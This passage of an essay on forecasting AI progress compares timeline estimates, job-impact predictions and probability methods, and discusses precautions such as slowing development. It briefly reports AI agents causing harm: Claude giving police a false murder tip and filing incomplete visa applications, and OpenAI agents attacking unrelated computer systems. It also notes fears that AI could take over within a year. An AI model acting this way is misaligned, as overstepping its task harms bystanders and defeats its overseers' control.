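It is hard to know how much to trust such a large revision. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Either the model was badly wrong or the new estimate is too high. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), notes that the 1.7 figure has much less public evidence behind it than the rise in benchmark scores. The team's simpler methods mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and filtering the full model to match METR's estimate gives February 2027.

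The ranges in the earlier forecasts have held up better than the medians. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The November forecast is near the early end of that range. Someone who had planned for the whole range would have had less to change than someone who had planned for January 2030.

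Other people have also moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, whose definition of slow takeoff opened this discussion, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are overreacting to the METR report because they had paid too little attention to what the companies were already saying.

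### A panel that expects mid-century

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels, published much later dates in June 2026. It had asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

This milestone is much broader than a Superhuman AI Researcher and closer to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Unlike the latter, the panel's AI has to beat only good professionals rather than the best. However, it has to do so in every such occupation, so one especially difficult occupation could delay it for years. The lower standard still makes the panel's milestone easier, so the definitions probably don't explain most of a gap of about 20 years.

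The panel also answered in April and May, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Together, this timing and superforecasters' record on capability are a good reason to expect the true date to be earlier than 2047. The record doesn't show how much earlier, because past errors differ too much to give a single correction. Superforecasters' revenue forecast was off by about half a year, while AI researchers' forecast for mathematics was off by 28 years.

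### The scares of early 2026

In February 2026, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay that compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic closed offices and schools. He warned that law, finance, medicine and other office work would soon go through what programmers had just experienced, and cited AI developers' estimates of one to five years.

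By those estimates, Shumer's forecast can't be shown wrong until 2031. The comparison with the pandemic suggested much faster change, since daily life changed within weeks in 2020. Ten months after the essay, AI had not changed office work outside software on anything like that scale. The share of US businesses using AI rose steadily, and few firms reported any effect on jobs.

Later that month, the investment newsletter Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment is 10.2% and share prices are 38% below their October 2026 peak. Companies replace office workers with AI and the workers spend less, which pushes more companies to cut costs. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction. It appeared while investors were already selling software shares.

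The memo described a first wave of layoffs in 2026 that raised profits and share prices. Several companies blamed AI for layoffs, but the best-known cases had other likely causes, and Todd found no large effect on employment or output by October. This is only weak evidence against Citrini, because most of the damage in the memo comes later. The memo's unemployment rate of 10.2% would be about six percentage points above the level of early 2026. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over three years, so Citrini's scenario requires job losses roughly nine times as large.

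The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days that technologies spread slowly and that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. So far it has been right about jobs, though Federal Reserve economists think software employment has grown more slowly than it would have without AI. Citadel Securities also argued that if companies automated very quickly, demand would drive up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. OpenAI's median researcher uses AI that would cost $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, so heavy use can already cost as much as a highly paid employee. But ordinary office work may need far less computing than AI research.

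### How the gradual camp has done

People who expected gradual change were right that AI would have little visible effect on total employment and output by 2026. But that was easy to predict, since even Todd, who thought there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while".

The gradual camp was less successful at predicting how much AI would be used. At the end of 2025, 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help, which is still a small share but over 40% higher than most forecasters had expected. The capability forecasts were also too low.

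A harder test, attributed to Narayanan, was whether a fairly general personal assistant would work out of the box by the end of 2026. By early December the evidence suggested that none did. The most accurate agent in Princeton's tracker, which covers models released up to May, failed one task in five. In October, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. AI Forecast Ledger, quoting The Verge, reports that Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website and given the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. An assistant that might do either does not work out of the box, although such incidents may be rare.

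The gradual view has therefore passed a test it could have failed. This is weak evidence for it, because the joint statement's remark about booking flights suggests that the other camp didn't expect such an assistant by now either.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made few other forecasts that anyone can score yet. They accept that methods may improve suddenly, so AI's rapid progress in mathematics doesn't count for or against them.

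### Why being right about capability is not enough

Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts show that a person can predict AI's capabilities well but their effects less well. He wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, and Asterisk later asked him to grade it in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). Scott Alexander calls the essay remarkably accurate in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, though he also helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than the essay predicted, while the predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen.

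The errors in *AI 2027* are similar. The scenario underestimated revenue, but the team's August review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), lists public attention to AI as the scenario's largest error, at least on the survey the team chose to measure it. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened. How voters and governments respond to AI depends on much more than what the models can do.

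A record of accurate forecasts about AI capability is a reason to trust someone's next capability forecast. It is also some reason to trust their forecasts of effects that depend directly on capability, such as the number of software flaws that AI finds. Forecasting jobs or economic growth also requires being right about reliability, bottlenecks and adoption, which a record of capability forecasts doesn't test.

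A result is stronger evidence for one view over another when the two views gave it very different odds. In 2022, Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 above 16%, and Christiano put it below 8%. The gold medal favours Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's by a factor of at least two, and over the superforecasters' by a factor of about seven.

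The lack of visible job losses does much less to show which camp is right. Suppose someone who expects sudden change had given a 90% chance that unemployment would show no clear effect of AI by the end of 2026, and someone who expects gradual change had given 99%. If there is no clear effect, the odds in favour of gradual change are multiplied by only 1.1.

The next few years should be more informative. Suppose the same two people put the chance of no clear effect by the end of 2028 at 50% and 95%. If there is still no clear effect by then, the odds move towards gradual change by a factor of 1.9. A clear effect would move them towards sudden disruption by a factor of 10.

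## Combining the estimates into a forecast

A forecast needs one stated event and a deadline. This example applies the first section's test for a sudden change in usefulness to ten large office occupations that the forecaster names beforehand. The event happens if, by the end of 2030, the share of work that employers let AI finish unchecked has risen from under 10% to over 50% within a two-year period in at least one of those occupations.

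The probabilities assigned to this event only illustrate how the method affects the answer, so readers should replace them with their own.

### A chain in which every link must hold

Suppose a forecaster thinks four things have to happen:

1. The capability trend continues (80%).
2. Agents become reliable enough to work unchecked (50%).
3. The remaining bottlenecks in the occupation fall at about the same time (40%).
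4. Employers adopt the agents quickly (40%).

If the links are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. Small errors in the same direction compound, so adding ten percentage points to each link would more than double the result, to 13.5%.

Longer chains are even more sensitive. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies ten probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The result is 0.4%, the same as if each probability were about 58%. If each were 80%, the result would be 11%. People who worry about AI also use chains. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks an argument for catastrophe into a series of premises and gives each a probability.

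### Several routes, any one of which is enough

Another forecaster may think the same event could come about in three ways. Software might become able to check most of the results in one occupation, so that employers stop paying people to do it (10%). AI might speed up AI research so much that reliable agents arrive early (15%). Or researchers might find an ability that many occupations are waiting for, such as learning on the job (20%). The event fails to happen only if all three routes fail, so if they are independent its probability is

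1 − (0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8) = 39%.

This is six times the chain's answer, although none of the figures is extreme. Much of the disagreement about sudden change comes from the choice between a chain and a set of alternatives. Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages between invention and economic effect, each with its own speed limit, which leads to a chain. The case for sudden change relies more on alternatives, since faster research might get AI past a threshold that today's methods would not reach. Two people could therefore accept all of METR's measurements and still make very different forecasts.

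A condition belongs in the chain only if the event could not happen without it. Reliability therefore does not belong there for occupations where a program can catch bad results. A route has to lead all the way to the event. An AI that learns on the job is not a complete route, because it has no effect until employers use it.

All three routes need quick adoption. If the chance of quick adoption is 40%, as in the chain, the route figures imply chances of 25%, 37.5% and 50% that AI is ready for employers to adopt. The chance that at least one route makes AI ready is 77%, and multiplying by 40% gives a total of 31%. Adding more routes that need quick adoption could never raise the total above 40%.

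### How correlation moves both answers

The links also share causes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI's recent gains extend to work that is hard to check (the "fast world") and a 60% chance that they mostly don't (the "slow world"). In the table, every link and route has the same overall probability as before but is more likely in the fast world than in the slow one. Within each world, the links and routes are independent.

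| | Fast world | Slow world | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trend continues | 95% | 70% | 80% |
| Reliability suffices | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Bottlenecks fall together | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Adoption is fast | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| All four links hold | 37% | 1% | 15% |
| Checkable fields | 22% | 2% | 10% |
| Research loop | 33% | 3% | 15% |
| Shared missing ability | 44% | 4% | 20% |
| At least one route works | 71% | 9% | 34% |

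The estimate for the chain rises from 6% to 15% because when one link holds, the others are more likely to hold too. The three routes tend to fail together, so having several gives less protection against failure, and their combined estimate falls from 39% to 34%. The two estimates now differ by a factor of about two instead of six.

Strong enough positive correlation can make the chain's estimate higher than the routes' estimate. With as much overlap as possible, the chain gives 40%, the probability of its least likely links, while the routes give only 20%, the probability of the most likely route. Correlation can also be negative, which could push the chain's estimate below 6%. For example, rapid progress might alarm governments into restricting AI, making fast adoption less likely just when capability was highest.

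A forecaster can avoid this correction by estimating the probability of each link assuming the earlier ones have held. In the table's example, fast adoption has a 40% chance at the outset but 65% once the first three links have held, because their holding makes the fast world much more likely.

People often fail to raise their estimates for later stages after assuming success in the earlier ones. *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how, in August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%. The original 2% may have been reasonable, but Trump's success in the first four stages should have raised the estimates for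 the last two.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky adds that even people who know about this problem find it hard to adjust their estimates enough when the earlier successes are only imagined. He recommends never multiplying stage probabilities, because anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. That goes too far, since multiplying the right conditional probabilities gives the right answer. Listing many routes to an event can also make it look likely. For example, ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one occurs.

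*On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* makes the more moderate point that forcing a question into parts can produce worse answers than judging it directly. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down an overall estimate first, then working out both structures and looking for the figures that explain any large gap.

### Four common mistakes

One mistake is to leave out links or routes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) studied diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into branches, and found that even experienced mechanics barely noticed missing branches. A forecaster can allow for this by adding an entry for things nobody has thought of. A fourth, unknown route with a 5% chance would raise the original 39% to 42%, while an unknown link with an 80% chance of holding would lower the chain's 6% to 5%.

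Another mistake is to treat correlated steps as independent. Lee and Thompson list four conditions for recursive self-improvement to be near. The first section mentioned two of them. The other two are that AI moves from narrow tasks to open-ended ones, and that both researchers at the leading companies and outside evaluators judge its work better than that of the best human coders. If each condition had a 60% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be 13%. But an AI that met the last condition would almost certainly write good code and be able to take on more of the engineers' work, so the chance of all four could be much closer to 60%.

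Those conditions also mostly concern engineering, while self-improvement requires AI to choose and judge research ideas as well. A forecaster who multiplied their probabilities and called the result the chance of recursive self-improvement would be giving the probability of a different event. Estimating reliability for the easiest of the ten occupations and adoption for the average one also mixes different events. Writing the full event above every estimate makes this error easier to notice.

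The last mistake is to treat the date when AI reaches a capability as the date when that capability has its impact. Suppose agents reach 50% success on an occupation's typical tasks in July 2028. On the curves discussed earlier, 99% success would follow 22 to 45 months later, between May 2030 and April 2032. Employers would then have at most seven months to hand half the work to agents before the deadline. The event could therefore miss the deadline even if the capability forecast is exactly right, unless the work needs less than 99% success or progress speeds up.

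### What should change the estimate

The readings in this table would be useful evidence over the next two years. The cut-offs are again judgement calls.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Raise the estimate if | Lower the estimate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% time horizon | Not published; probably two to four years behind the 50% horizon at the current pace | METR measures it and it doubles at least every four months | It less than doubles in a year while the 50% horizon keeps its pace |
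| Outcome consistency between runs | 0.81–0.87 for the four most accurate agents in Princeton's tracker | The best agents pass 0.95 by the end of 2027 | They are still below 0.90 |
| Judgement tasks | METR rates the best designs "borderline above the bar"; reviewers rejected both research papers | METR uses such designs in its own work, or reviewers accept the papers | Neither happens by the end of 2027 |
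| Research speed-up | 1.4 to 1.9 times the earlier pace | Outside evaluators measure 2.5 or more | Anthropic's figure falls below 1.4 |
| Output per worker in firms built around AI | No good data | It reaches twice that of similar firms within two years | It is less than 25% higher after two years |

Two of the rows should get new measurements regularly. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research as models and their scaffolds improve. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators whose access is similar to that of employees, so these evaluators should be able to measure the research speed-up again. The last row will be the hardest to fill, because young firms often grow quickly for reasons unrelated to AI.

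Suppose a forecaster starts at 25%, roughly the average of the two answers after allowing for correlation. If a reading is twice as likely when the event is coming as when it isn't, that reading raises the forecast to 40%. Five such readings would raise it to 91% if they were independent. But a single strong new model could improve most of the rows at once, so the five might count as only two independent readings, which would raise the forecast to 57%.

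### Decisions that cannot wait for the answer

Williams argues that because no sceptical argument is decisive, even sceptics have to allow that rapid, radical change may come. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. How much weight it should get depends on what a precaution costs. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the sudden change came is worth taking when the probability of that change is above C/L.

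A precaution that would prevent a loss 20 times its cost is worthwhile if the probability of sudden disruption is above 5%, so the forecasters at 6% and 39% should both support it. If it would prevent a loss only five times its cost, the cut-off is 20% and they should disagree. They could agree on many decisions without agreeing on the forecast. This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any precaution. Anyone proposing a precaution should show that it would work and count the harm it might do if change turns out to be gradual.

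One possible precaution is to slow AI development. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to set a deliberate pace. Once those tools exist, governments could decide whether to use them.

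In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argues for starting to slow AI down now, because it is increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task (Amodei, 2026). He fears that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling powerful ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

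*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) argues that AI has no fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what companies and governments do. A forecast should therefore state which policies it assumes. The essay proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, as well as limits on how quickly AI companies can advance. One such limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve later ones. The company could still sell the model during that period, so the limit would do ordinary customers little harm if the sceptics are right.

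The waiting period might not delay AI much, though. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even if each extra day of waiting added as much delay, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a similar estimate of 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all office work. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right.

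Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, a step Amodei calls "very substantial". Lifland estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the model used for this estimate puts the figure slightly too low.

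Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all and notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. This is a strong objection to voluntary promises but a weaker one to government-enforced laws, provided that the leading companies don't write them.

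Kapoor and colleagues put more emphasis on preparing society for capable AI. They expect such models to remain widely available, so they want society to build many kinds of defence rather than rely mainly on making the models safe. They consider resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time but warn against protecting existing institutions from all change, because those institutions also need serious reform.

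Much of this would be worth doing under either forecast. A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is better off whether the cause is an AI attack, a rushed repair or a power cut. The main weakness of relying on resilience is that it takes a long time to build. A four-month delay might let companies repair their most urgent software flaws, but would be too short to reform a drug regulator.
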